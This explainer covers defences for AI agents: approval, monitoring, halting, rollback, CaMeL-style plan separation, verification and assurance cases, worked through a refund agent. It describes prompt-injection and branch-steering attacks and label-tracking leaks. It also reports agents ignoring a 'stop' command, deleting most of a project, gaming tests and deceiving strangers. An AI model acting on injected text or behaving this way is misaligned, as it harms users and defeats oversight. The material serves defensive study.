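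The same tests show that blocking alone can keep an agent from finishing much of its work. On one benchmark, a protected agent completed 88% of its tasks. It completed 35% without the software's suggestions for dealing with a blocked call, and 56.5% without temporary copies. No attack succeeded in either case. APPA's guarantee depends on developers describing each tool correctly. If they label sellers' notes as trusted, the software will treat a dishonest seller's note as trusted.

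### Human approval

The retailer wants a person, not a rule or a model, to judge some calls. In APPA's customer-service example, a large refund requires a manager's approval. The software holds the call and sends its exact contents to the manager, whose approval works once and only for that call. If the manager approves £54 and the model then requests £540, the second request needs a new approval. *Agenra* also records consent that a call can use only once.

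This procedure guarantees that the specified calls don't run without permission, but the manager may still approve a bad one. She may also have too many requests to consider each properly. If the retailer pays 1,000 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes more than 33 hours a day. Reviewing only refunds over £200 would take less than two hours if they make up 5% of the total.

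Users often respond to frequent requests by approving everything. Failures of human review contributed to the problems in 105 of the 290 reports in Zhong and colleagues' study. In 80 of these, users or their settings had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the action would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file can contain any program. These figures don't show how often approval fails, because people seldom publish a report when a reviewer prevents an accident.

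Rigid restrictions can make the problem worse. Some agent products run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can access. Sandboxes have blocked legitimate tests and software builds, and the agent has then asked the user to run the command without protection. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, switched off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

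A supervisor can make a better decision if the request describes the effect and the evidence. For the kettle, she needs the amount, the order total, the delivery date and what the customer wrote about the damage. If the agent summarises the claim, an error in the summary can mislead her too, so she should also have the original ticket.

### Monitoring and halting

A monitor can catch problems that only become apparent over several calls. It collects the agents' actions, compares them with rules or has another model assess them, and alerts staff to anything suspicious. For example, forty £54 refunds to accounts at the same address may look suspicious even if each one looks normal on its own. A monitor that can't block actions directly doesn't prevent the first harmful call, and staff have to recognise the alert and act on it. During the OpenAI incident, staff investigated an alert and let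 the run continue.

The possible loss depends on how quickly staff can react. If agents can issue *r* refunds an hour, each refund is at most *m* pounds and staff need *t* hours to stop them, then the loss during that time is at most

r × t × m

At 100 refunds an hour and £54 each, a delay of half an hour could cost £2,700. If the payment system allows only 20 refunds an hour, the same delay costs at most £540, although customers may have to wait longer during busy periods.

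To stop an agent reliably, staff need a control outside the conversation. Yue typed "stop" into the chat, but the agent carried on until she killed its processes. A supervisor at the retailer could instead turn on a switch that the policy check reads before every tool call. The check would then refuse all further calls, whatever the model produces. Staff can also revoke the agent's access tokens, in case part of the system bypasses the check.

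This prevents new calls through the controlled tools, but it doesn't recall a payment that the bank has already received. A program that the agent started may keep running after the agent stops, so staff need a separate way to stop it. Stopping halfway can also lead to duplicate payments. If the agent has paid a £54 refund but hasn't recorded it, the next run may treat the claim as unpaid and pay it again.

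### Undoing what the agent did

If an action is easy to reverse, the agent can proceed without approval and a person can review the result later. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that allows this. It stores an agent's changes separately from the original files but shows the agent the files as if the changes had taken effect. After each command, the system saves a snapshot and lists what changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can make the changes permanent.

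They tested it with 11 commands that had hidden harmful effects, such as a tool for checking code that also deleted source files. In eight cases, Claude detected the damage and restored the files. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them. In one of these, a script copied a project's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and Claude treated this as normal. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, and unexpected changes may be harder to notice in larger ones.

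YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code asked the user for permission an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 times without YoloFS. The success rate was about the same, at 99% and 98%. YoloFS still asks the user before an agent opens files that the user hasn't already allowed or denied, because once an agent has read a password, no file system can undo that.

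Actions that span several systems need a record of what has finished. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses write-ahead logging, a database technique. The system logs each action with its status, so that after a crash it can find unfinished work and complete or reverse it. It also locks a shared record while an agent is using it. For the retailer, the lock would prevent two agents from opening the same order, finding no earlier refund and both paying £54.

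A refund that has reached the customer's bank can't be reversed in the same way. Mandl and colleagues note that there is often no general way to roll back a process spread over several systems, so developers plan a compensating action for each step. The retailer could charge the customer's card again, but she might have cancelled the card or might dispute the charge. Holding each refund for an hour before sending it to the bank would be safer, but honest customers would have to wait.

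If the confirmation of a refund is lost, APPA's log contains no successful refund, so a rule against paying twice would allow another attempt. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend checking whether the refund went through or attaching a unique number to each payment. If the agent retries with the same number, the payment service matches it to the earlier request and doesn't pay again.

### A wrong refund that passes every check

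Suppose another customer writes, "My kettle has a crack in it. Can I have my money back?" She dropped it yesterday but doesn't say so. The policy covers goods that arrive damaged, and the agent assumes hers did. It should have asked when the crack appeared. Instead, it verifies her identity, looks up the order and policy, and requests a refund of £54 to her original card.

| Control | Result for this refund |
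|---|---|
| Credentials and tools | The agent has access to this customer's order and the refund tool. |
| Policy check | The order is nine days old, the item isn't on clearance, and the amount and card are correct. |
| Labels | The retailer allows customers' reports of damage to lead to refunds. |
| Human approval | The amount is below £200, so the supervisor doesn't review it. |
| Monitoring and halting | The refund looks like hundreds of others, and nobody has a reason to stop it. |
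| Undoing | Nobody notices the mistake before the hour ends and the bank receives the payment. |

The rule fails to catch the mistake because the shop's database has no reliable record of when the kettle cracked. The retailer could require a photograph, but that wouldn't show when the crack happened, and some honest customers would give up on their claims. It could have a supervisor review every damage claim. She would also depend on the customer's account, but she might ask the question that the agent left out.

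The retailer could make it a rule that customers must answer "Was it cracked when you opened the box?" before any refund for damage. This would catch only those who answer honestly, and it would add a step for a customer who had already explained that her kettle arrived in pieces. For each such detail, the retailer has to choose between another fixed rule and the model's judgement. The cap limits the loss from a mistake on this order to £54, but it has no effect on how often the agent makes mistakes.

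## How much of an agent's path should be fixed in code?

The customer who dropped her kettle got a refund because the agent never asked when the crack appeared. If a program asks this and uses a model only to read the ticket and the customer's reply, the model can't skip the question.

Agent designs differ in whether a programmer or a model decides the next step. In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the steps in advance and uses a model only for particular jobs within them. In a plan-first design, a model writes the whole plan before it reads any untrusted data, and ordinary code carries the plan out. In a free loop with a checked exit, the model chooses each step as it goes, but its result takes effect only after passing a fixed check. In a fully free loop, the model's tool calls take effect immediately.

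### The refund agent as a fixed workflow

A fixed workflow for the kettle could look like this:

```
order = the order linked to the customer's login
if order is over 30 days old or a clearance item: refuse
problem = model(ticket; answer "damaged", "late" or "other")
if problem is not "damaged": hand the ticket to a person
reply = ask "Was it damaged when you opened the box?"
answer = model(reply; answer "yes", "no" or "unclear")
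if answer is "yes": issue_refund(order.total, order.card)
otherwise: hand the ticket to a person
```

The model has two jobs, and each has three possible answers. It can misread a reply and cause a wrong refund, but it can't choose the amount or pay before the customer has answered. A reviewer can confirm these limits by reading eight lines of code.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that code should control the order of steps whenever a task has a known structure. In their example, an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A model in charge of the loop may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early. A better model makes these errors less often, but only a loop in code guarantees eight summaries, so the program runs the loop and uses the model to write each summary.

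This also changes what the model reads. In a free loop, the context grows with every step. In Qi and colleagues' design, a model call receives the context of the functions that led to it, plus a short summary of each related call that has finished. The rules in the program still apply even if a summary omits a fact, which can happen.

The code needn't fix every step of the workflow. For an open-ended task such as looking for security flaws, the program can set a maximum number of steps and a condition for stopping, while the model chooses each step. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be the better controller for exploratory work with no known stages.

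Qi and colleagues' computer-use agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 93.5% of the browser tasks in the OSWorld benchmark and 80.0% of the multi-application tasks, with at most 15 steps per task. A public leaderboard lists the same model at 78.5% and 60.2% with up to 100 steps. The gap is large, but the two agents may also differ in their prompts and tools, and Qi and colleagues report results for only three of the benchmark's ten domains.

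### Using the model before deployment

Developers can also have the model do all its work before any customer sends a message. Trooskens and colleagues (2026) call this approach Compiled AI. As Mandl and colleagues describe it, a model generates code, which runs without a model once it has passed validation.

The retailer could have a model read the refund policy and write a function that applies the thirty-day rule, the exclusion of clearance items and the £200 threshold. A programmer would review and test the function like any other code. No wording in a ticket could then change how the function applies those rules. But the function can't interpret a sentence like "it was already like that", so the retailer would need a person, a model or a form with fixed answers for that part.

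Qi and colleagues use a similar method for repairs. When a function fails its tests, a model proposes a replacement, and the program adopts it only if it passes every test. The quality of the tests is therefore important, because a replacement that refunds clearance items could pass if no test includes one.

### Six patterns against prompt injection

Research on prompt injection has produced several designs between a fixed workflow and a free loop. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six patterns that approach this goal.

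| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to an action on a fixed list and doesn't read the result. | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside data. | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Make the answer for the attacker's own document wrong |
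| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools. Another reads untrusted text and has no tools. | Falsify the values that come from the text |
| Code then execute | A model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted data. | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the customer's message before a model writes the reply. | Influence the steps before the removal |

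For a furniture shop's support agent, one of their ten case studies, they suggest the action selector and context minimisation. Context minimisation also suits a car dealer's chatbot. A customer asks for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the message, so the model that writes the reply reads only the query's results.

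Taken literally, the principle would rule out any refund that depends on a customer's account of the damage. The retailer has to relax it by letting that account trigger a refund, but only for the order total and to the original card.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known system that follows the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables. The privileged model never reads those results.

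Suppose a member of staff asks the agent to deal with ticket 8812 about order 4417. The privileged model could write:

```
ticket = read_ticket(8812)
damaged = quarantined_model(ticket, "Did it arrive damaged?", yes or no)
order = look_up_order(4417)
if damaged == "yes":
    issue_refund(4417, order.total, order.card)
```

Like APPA's temporary copy of the agent, the quarantined model can't pass on a false claim that a supervisor has approved £500, so the claim can't add a step to the plan.

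Fixing the steps doesn't protect the values in them. A plan that copied the refund amount from the ticket would pay whatever the customer had typed. CaMeL therefore attaches capabilities to every value, which list the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks the capabilities of the arguments. For a refund, the policy could require the amount and card to come from the shop's database.

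Like Progent, CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy, so the privileged model must work from a request by staff and never read the ticket. But the model would then write nearly the same plan for every complaint about a cracked kettle, and the retailer could review one plan and keep it as a fixed workflow. CaMeL is more useful when trusted staff make varied requests, such as to refund everyone who wrote in this morning about a recalled batch.

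### What the separation costs

Like APPA's labels, these protections also block legitimate work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, lose up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

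Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks. It completed 49, and in another 22 the plan didn't accomplish the task. A stronger planner would probably do better on those 22. But CaMeL also blocked at least 17 harmless plans for breaking its security rules, and a better planner might not avoid all of those blocks.

Many ordinary tasks depend on outside data. For example, an agent paying an invoice needs the account number printed on it, and a policy that allows only trusted account numbers will block the payment. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) measured the effect with a system that writes one complete plan per request and checks every flow of data before any tool runs. No injection on AgentDojo succeeded under one type of attack, but the checks lowered task success from 53.0% to 29.0% when there was no attack.

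Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons are unfair. In practice, an unprotected agent also needs someone to approve its consequential actions, but benchmarks let it act without approval and count the task as complete. They propose counting the tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions / all tasks

Earlier studies compared protected agents that were allowed no approvals (k = 0) with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited approvals. When Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions for both, even basic data tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. An agent that knew the rules and took them into account when planning needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

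Part of this saving comes from approving data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can mark the email as trustworthy once and let the agent do all ten. This is quicker than approving ten separate actions, but the user may miss an eleventh job that an attacker has hidden in the text.

### Leaks and lies

CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program designed to reveal whether a customer's bank balance is high. A variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A later step can then email an outsider based on that variable.

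Their own system, LLMbda, has machine-checked proofs that labels follow data correctly through any program written in it, including model-generated programs. On the banking tasks, an agent built with it completed about as many as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proofs don't cover whether people labelled the data correctly or wrote sensible rules.

An agent can follow its plan correctly and still act on false information. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to write a branch for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie notice. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent will follow its own plan and click on it. The researchers call this branch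 steering. Cross-checking the screenshot against the page's code, or asking another model to verify it, did not reliably stop such attacks.

A dishonest customer can do the same to the refund plan by claiming that her kettle arrived cracked. Her answer sends the plan down the branch that issues a refund, even though she adds no instruction and changes no amount.

Plans for screens were also much longer, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. About half of the steps in the screen plans never ran. The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, meaning that of 109 tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the plan-first agent solved 57% within five attempts. It solved 28% on the first attempt, which is the more relevant figure for a retailer that can pay each refund only once.

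### What can someone prove about a plan?

A complete plan is a program, so software can check it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, converts each CaMeL plan into a finite set of states with the possible moves between them. A program called a model checker then tests the plan against rules in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. For the refund agent, two rules could be:

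AG(issue_refund ⇒ identity_checked)

AG(open_ticket ⇒ AF close_ticket)

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". So the plan must never pay anyone before checking their identity, and it must eventually close every ticket it opens. A check on a single tool call can enforce the identity rule if it has a record of earlier steps, but it can't establish that the agent will close the ticket later.

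If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that leads to the violation, and the planner tries again. In one experiment, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans for handling security alerts, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the result illustrates the method and doesn't measure how often real plans are unsafe. Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are unknown until the plan runs. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies in advance.

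*Soteria* (2026) combines verified plans with enforcement during the run. It treats a task as a set of states and refuses any tool call not listed for the current state. A refund agent built this way couldn't call the payment tool until it reached the payment state.

Plan length limits all these methods. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in restricted settings such as customer service. A refund falls well within that range. Plans of 50 to 500 or more actions, which are common in software engineering, are beyond existing methods, according to the survey.

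### A free loop with a checked exit

Mandl and colleagues leave the path open and control what comes out of it. In their Deterministic Envelope, the agent starts from an accepted state, works in any order it likes and ends with a result *y*. Before the run, the developers choose which properties of the result matter to later steps. If π(y) is the list of those properties, two results are equivalent when their lists match:

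y ≡ y′ ⇔ π(y) = π(y′)

The developers also fix a set of exit conditions, *C*, and the process accepts a result only if its properties meet them:

accept y ⇔ π(y) satisfies C

For the refund agent, π could contain the order, the proposed action, the amount, the card, whether the identity check passed, and the customer's answer about the damage.

Two runs can both produce acceptable results without those results being equivalent. One run may propose a refund for a cracked kettle and another a replacement, and the conditions may allow both. Mandl and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the check, although two customers who learn they were treated differently might. If the retailer wants the same outcome for both customers, it has to narrow the conditions.

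Their example is a coding agent that adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment service. One version passes all seven exit conditions. Another works but uses a library that isn't on the approved list, so the process rejects it. A third version has different code from the accepted one but the same relevant properties, so it also passes. However, no condition covers account numbers typed in lower case, so one accepted version might allow them and another might not. The agent also must not be able to edit the tests, since it could then pass by weakening them.

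An exit check comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. Mandl and colleagues therefore require a check before any irreversible effect, or some way to isolate or compensate for it. The refund agent can look things up freely, but it must not hold the payment tool:

```
let the model look up records and ask the customer questions
require it to end with a proposal: refund, replace, refuse or hand over
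check the proposal against C, using the shop's own records
if it passes: ordinary code carries out the proposal
```

The agent's messages need some control too. If the agent tells a customer that her refund is on its way and the check then rejects it, the shop has made a promise that it can't withdraw without her knowing.

How much freedom an agent should have depends on how easily people can check a result and whether they can undo it. Mandl and colleagues suggest giving the agent a wide range of action and accepting its results automatically when they are easy to check and undo. They suggest requiring human approval, or using no model at all during the run, when results are hard to check and impossible to undo. A retailer can easily check the amount of a refund but not whether the kettle arrived cracked, so by this rule a person should approve every damage claim. For £54, the retailer may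 reasonably decide to accept some wrong refunds instead. Mandl and colleagues have not yet tested the design on real processes.

### An experiment on fixed plans

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) tested whether such constraints make agents more repeatable. Two open-weight models each performed two invented tasks, calculating expected losses on loans and classifying the clauses of a contract. Each task had four fixed steps. In the first version, the agents worked in a free loop. The second version permitted only one tool per step, checked each output and limited retries. The third also required the model to submit a plan in a fixed format, and no tool ran until the plan matched the required steps. Dhage ran each combination 100 times and measured the share of runs whose complete record was identical to the most common one.

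| Task and model | Free loop | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract, Qwen 7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma 27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract, Gemma 27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Fixing the steps alone made the records significantly less repeatable in both contract tests. Checking the plan then removed nearly all the variation. (The paper's abstract gives 1.00 for all four combinations, but in two loan runs Qwen failed to call a tool.)

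The improvement is smaller than it appears. In successful runs, the order of tools and the final results were already almost constant in the free loop. The wording of the plan varied, for example between "load_document" and "Load Document". The final version recorded a standard form of the plan instead of the model's own words, so this difference had to disappear. Most of the original runs were probably already equivalent by Mandl and colleagues' definition, because no later step used the wording.

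The experiment therefore provides little evidence that checking a plan makes an agent choose better or more consistent actions. Both models used 15% to 17% fewer tokens with the final version than with the free loop, but the effect on running time depended on the model. Qwen finished 14% to 25% sooner, while Gemma took 41% to 47% longer. Both models are small, and the tasks had only one correct path. A refund agent that has to choose between asking a question and handing over a ticket could behave quite differently.

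### Three refund agents compared

| | Fixed workflow | Plan-first | Free loop with a checked exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer wants a blue kettle if there is one and a refund if not | It hands the ticket to a person. | It can do this if the planner expected such a request. | The model can check the stock and propose either. |
| A seller's note falsely claims that a supervisor approved £500 | The workflow never reads the note. | The note can't add a step, and the policy rejects an amount taken from it. | The note may mislead the model, but the check rejects £500 for a £54 order. |
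| A customer dropped her kettle | The program always asks about the damage, but she may lie. | The agent asks only if the plan includes the question. | The model may forget to ask, unless the check requires an answer. |
| What someone can prove | The order of steps for every ticket, before deployment | The order of steps in each plan, before it runs | The checked properties of every accepted result |

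None of the three can verify that a customer is telling the truth. They differ mainly in how they handle tickets that nobody foresaw, which the fixed workflow sends to staff and the free loop tries to resolve.

The retailer can estimate what this costs. Suppose that out of 1,000 tickets a day, the workflow hands 100 more to staff than the free loop does, and each takes five minutes. At £15 an hour, that costs £125 a day. If the free loop makes five more wrong refunds of £54 than the workflow, it loses £270, and the workflow is cheaper. If it makes only two more, it loses £108 and is slightly cheaper than the workflow, even before counting customers who would rather not wait for a person.

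A fixed path can itself also be wrong, as it would be for the bank customer in τ-Knowledge whose card the agent had to cancel instead of freezing. A programmer could add a branch for that card, but someone would have to find every such case in the bank's rules.

### Can better models replace the constraints?

Each constraint removes some of the flexibility the retailer wanted from an agent, so it might prefer to wait for a model that needs fewer of them. A model trained to resist injected instructions can still take an account number from an invoice, which the strictest tracking prevents. Better judgement also helps with mistakes that no rule describes, such as forgetting to ask about the crack. Models have improved, too. The largest ones followed misleading past decisions less often in the approval experiments, and newer ones resist AgentDojo's attacks without any added defence.

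Current models still sometimes follow instructions planted in the data they read. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition in which people made 272,000 attempts to plant such instructions. All 13 frontier models obeyed some of them, with attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The paper also cites a benchmark on which attacks on six frontier models succeeded 13% to 43% of the time, so the rate depends heavily on the attack.

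Even the lowest of these rates is a problem if attackers can keep trying, as with the dishonest seller's ten delivery notes. At 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. A retailer might accept that risk for a refund capped at £54, but a bank could not accept it for an agent that can transfer any sum to any account. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depended on the current kind of language model. The competition's results are consistent with that view, though they don't show how low the rates could eventually go.

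Better models can also make constrained designs more useful. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, plan-first agents solved between 65% and 68% of a set of tasks within five attempts, whichever of three very different models they used to read the screen. The choice of planner made a larger difference, because strong planners foresaw more of what could go wrong. A retailer that upgrades its planning model may therefore get better plans and fewer handovers while keeping the checks.

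A retailer can send ordinary damage claims through the fixed workflow and unusual ones to a free loop that can only propose a refund. If the loop's proposals prove reliable for some type of ticket, the retailer can let it handle more tickets of that type. The retailer has much less reason to remove the check before payment, since comparing £54 with the order total takes almost no computation and rarely stops a refund that the customer should get.

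## What can an assurance case for an agent claim?

Before the retailer lets an agent handle more tickets by itself, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Engineers in some industries set out such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It contains claims about the system, evidence such as proofs and test results, and the reasons the evidence supports the claims. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in the UK have to write one, which they call a safety case.

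A good assurance case for the refund agent divides the claim that the agent is safe into smaller claims and gives separate evidence for each. If the case reports only that the agent passed 3,000 tests, without arguing why that result shows the agent is safe, readers can't tell whether the test tickets resemble those of real customers or whether the shop still uses the model it tested.

### Why the usual evidence falls short

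Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone could never show that an aircraft meets this target, because by the 3/*n* rule for clean runs, engineers would need three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 340,000 years of flying. They therefore rely heavily on how developers built and checked the software. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from members of the same team, cites DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which requires deterministic behaviour and extensive testing.

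Determinism is useful in conventional software because one test can represent every case that takes the same branch. Batch-invariant kernels could make the agent's model deterministic too, but a correct decision on one ticket would still be weak evidence of how the agent would handle a ticket with different wording.

Aviation engineers also trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. The retailer can trace its thirty-day rule to a sentence on a policy page but not to any part of the model, and nobody can search the model for behaviour outside the requirements.

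Test coverage is no more helpful. For the most critical aviation software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In many language models, nearly every parameter takes part in computing every token, so processing a single ticket would cover almost all of the model.

This evidence still supports claims about the refund function, the policy check and the rest of the harness. The assurance case therefore has to separate claims that depend only on ordinary code from claims that depend on the model.

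### Claims that someone can prove

Suppose the retailer claims that no refund above £200 leaves the shop without a supervisor's approval. A proof can treat the model as a source of arbitrary tool calls. For every call *a* that it might produce,

paid(a) ⇒ amount(a) ≤ £200 or approved(a)

The argument depends on three facts about the code. Only the refund function holds the payment credential. It rejects any amount above £200 unless it finds an approval for that order, amount and card. Only a supervisor's account can create an approval. None of these facts concerns the model, so the claim holds for any ticket, even if the retailer changes models.

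A system can satisfy a proved claim and still allow what the claim was meant to prevent. The refund rule described earlier checks each refund separately against the £200 limit. An agent could refund a £450 order in three payments of £150 without approval, because each payment is under the limit and the total doesn't exceed the order's price. The retailer should apply the limit to the sum of all refunds on the order, and lock the order during each payment.

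The assumptions behind the proof can also be wrong. The shop might give the agent a tool for issuing gift vouchers, and the agent could then use vouchers to pay out more than £200. The case should list each assumption so that someone can check it when the tools change.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the system slightly differently. It treats both the model and the harness as sources of failures that are hard to predict, and considers tool access and the execution environment well suited to deterministic controls. Grouping the harness with the model makes sense for the parts that summarise a conversation or retrieve memories, since these change what the model reads. But the code that compares a refund with £200 is deterministic whichever part of the system contains it.

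### Claims that need statistics

No comparable proof exists for the claim that refund decisions follow the shop's policy. The retailer first has to state the claim in a form that evidence can support: "For tickets in the operating domain, at most 0.1% of decisions break the written policy, given the customer's statements and the shop's records." The last clause is needed because no test of the agent can show whether a customer dropped her kettle.

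About 3,000 clean runs on randomly chosen tickets would support this claim with 95% confidence, if the grader misses nothing. The claim is about an average, so it doesn't limit what an attacker can do. The retailer can, however, prove a limit on how much money an attacker can take from each account. If the refund function pays each account at most £200 a month without approval, nothing an attacker writes can make it pay more than that to one account. The total loss then depends on how many accounts an attacker can open and use.

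| Claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No order gets more than £200 in refunds without approval | A proof about the refund function, and a list of everything that can move money | A voucher tool that nobody listed |
| At most 0.1% of decisions break the policy | A graded random sample of tickets | A new model, a new type of ticket or a lenient grader |
| Staff can stop all refunds within five minutes | Timed drills | A payment queue outside the staff's control |
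| No wording can persuade the agent to pay wrongly | None that would be sufficient | A new attack |

The retailer should drop the last claim and rely on the limit per account.

### When two checks share a blind spot

Suppose a large retailer's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and 0.5% of its proposals are wrong. A second model reviews every proposal before it takes effect and catches 95% of the wrong ones. The number of errors left each day is

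10,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.95) = 2.5

If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the agent, it may catch only 60%:

10,000 × 0.005 × (1 − 0.60) = 20

If each error is a wrong £54 refund, the daily loss rises from £135 to £1,080. The share of correct decisions falls from 99.975% to 99.8%.

Such a gap can arise if testers measure the reviewer on mistakes they planted, such as a £540 refund for a £54 kettle. The agent's own mistakes may be of another kind, such as assuming that a kettle arrived cracked. A reviewer built on the same model and reading the same ticket will probably make the same assumption. Suppose the reviewer shares 37% of the agent's mistakes. If it catches none of those and 95% of the others, its overall catch rate is 60%.

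The probability of an error getting through is

P(agent wrong) × P(reviewer misses it | agent wrong)

The retailer can replace the second factor with the reviewer's miss rate from another set of mistakes only if the case shows that the reviewer does equally well on both sets. The Princeton University researchers warn of a similar effect in systems with several agents, where one agent can accept the previous agent's bad output as a premise.

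To measure the second factor, people can grade a random sample of the agent's proposals without knowing the reviewer's verdicts, then count how many of the wrong proposals the reviewer flagged. If the sample contained 59 wrong proposals and the reviewer flagged them all, the retailer could be 95% confident that the reviewer's catch rate is at least 95%. But at an error rate of 0.5%, people would have to grade about 11,800 proposals to find 59 wrong ones, which would take more than 390 hours at two minutes each. Looking only at mistakes the reviewer has already found would be much quicker, but the catch rate would then always be 100%.

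A reviewer is more likely to be independent of the agent if it uses different evidence. A function that reads the delivery date from the database can't misinterpret the customer's wording, but it also can't detect that the agent didn't ask about the crack. A model from another company might miss different errors, but the retailer would still have to measure which ones it misses.

False alarms can make the supervisor's review less reliable. Of the 10,000 proposals, 9,950 are correct. If the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of those, the supervisor receives 199 correct proposals a day alongside about 48 incorrect ones. About four in five alerts are false, so she may begin to approve flagged proposals out of habit.

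### How a valid case goes out of date

Everything so far supports a claim about one version of the system in one operating domain. The refund agent's domain could be limited to tickets in English from logged-in customers about household goods, with conversations short enough that the harness never summarises them. Code can enforce these limits and send other tickets to staff. Yue's agent had no such limit when she moved it from a test inbox to her real one.

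ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers much of what organisations must do as their systems change. It requires them to keep AI components under version control, maintain an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, log what the system and its users do, and repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use. It recommends, but does not require, a log of changes to system prompts, the ability to restore a known good state, and new security tests after a major update. David C organised his advice on prompt injection around an earlier version of the standard.

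For an agent, the recommendations matter as much as the requirements. One extra sentence in the instructions can change which refunds the agent approves, so the retailer can't judge whether an update is "major" by its size. It would be better to list the versions that each claim depends on. If the model changes, the proof about the £200 limit still holds, but the retailer has to repeat the graded sample and remeasure the reviewer's catch rate, because that rate applies only to a particular pair of agent and reviewer.

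The retailer can fix the versions of its own instructions and tools. If the model is hosted, the retailer depends on the provider to keep the model version fixed, and ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned interfaces and early access to new models. The retailer cannot control how customers use the agent, so it should also repeat tests at regular intervals, even when nothing in the system has changed.

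### Records, incidents and withdrawal

If a customer disputes a decision in March, someone has to be able to reconstruct it in June. For the kettle, the retailer could keep a record like this:

```
run: ticket 8812, order 4417, start and end times
versions: model, instructions, harness, tools, refund rule, reviewer
inputs: every context the model received, in full
data: the order record and policy page as they were that day
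outputs: every message and tool call, including refused calls
decision: results of the policy check and review, any approval
payment: amount, card, payment number, the bank's reply
```

A record of the agent's decision needs to include the policy text that the model read, not just a link, because somebody may edit the page later. An explanation that the model writes afterwards can't replace this record, since it is a new output and may not reflect what led to the decision. David C suggests that operators consider logging the model's full input and output, and watch for failed tool calls, because attackers often need several attempts. These logs contain customers' addresses and complaints, so the retailer has to restrict who can read them. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that protects users' privacy as an open problem.

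The retailer must also decide what counts as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI.) The actions need not cause harm, and the operator's limits may be implicit. What AISI's agents did would therefore count, although nobody had told them not to deceive strangers.

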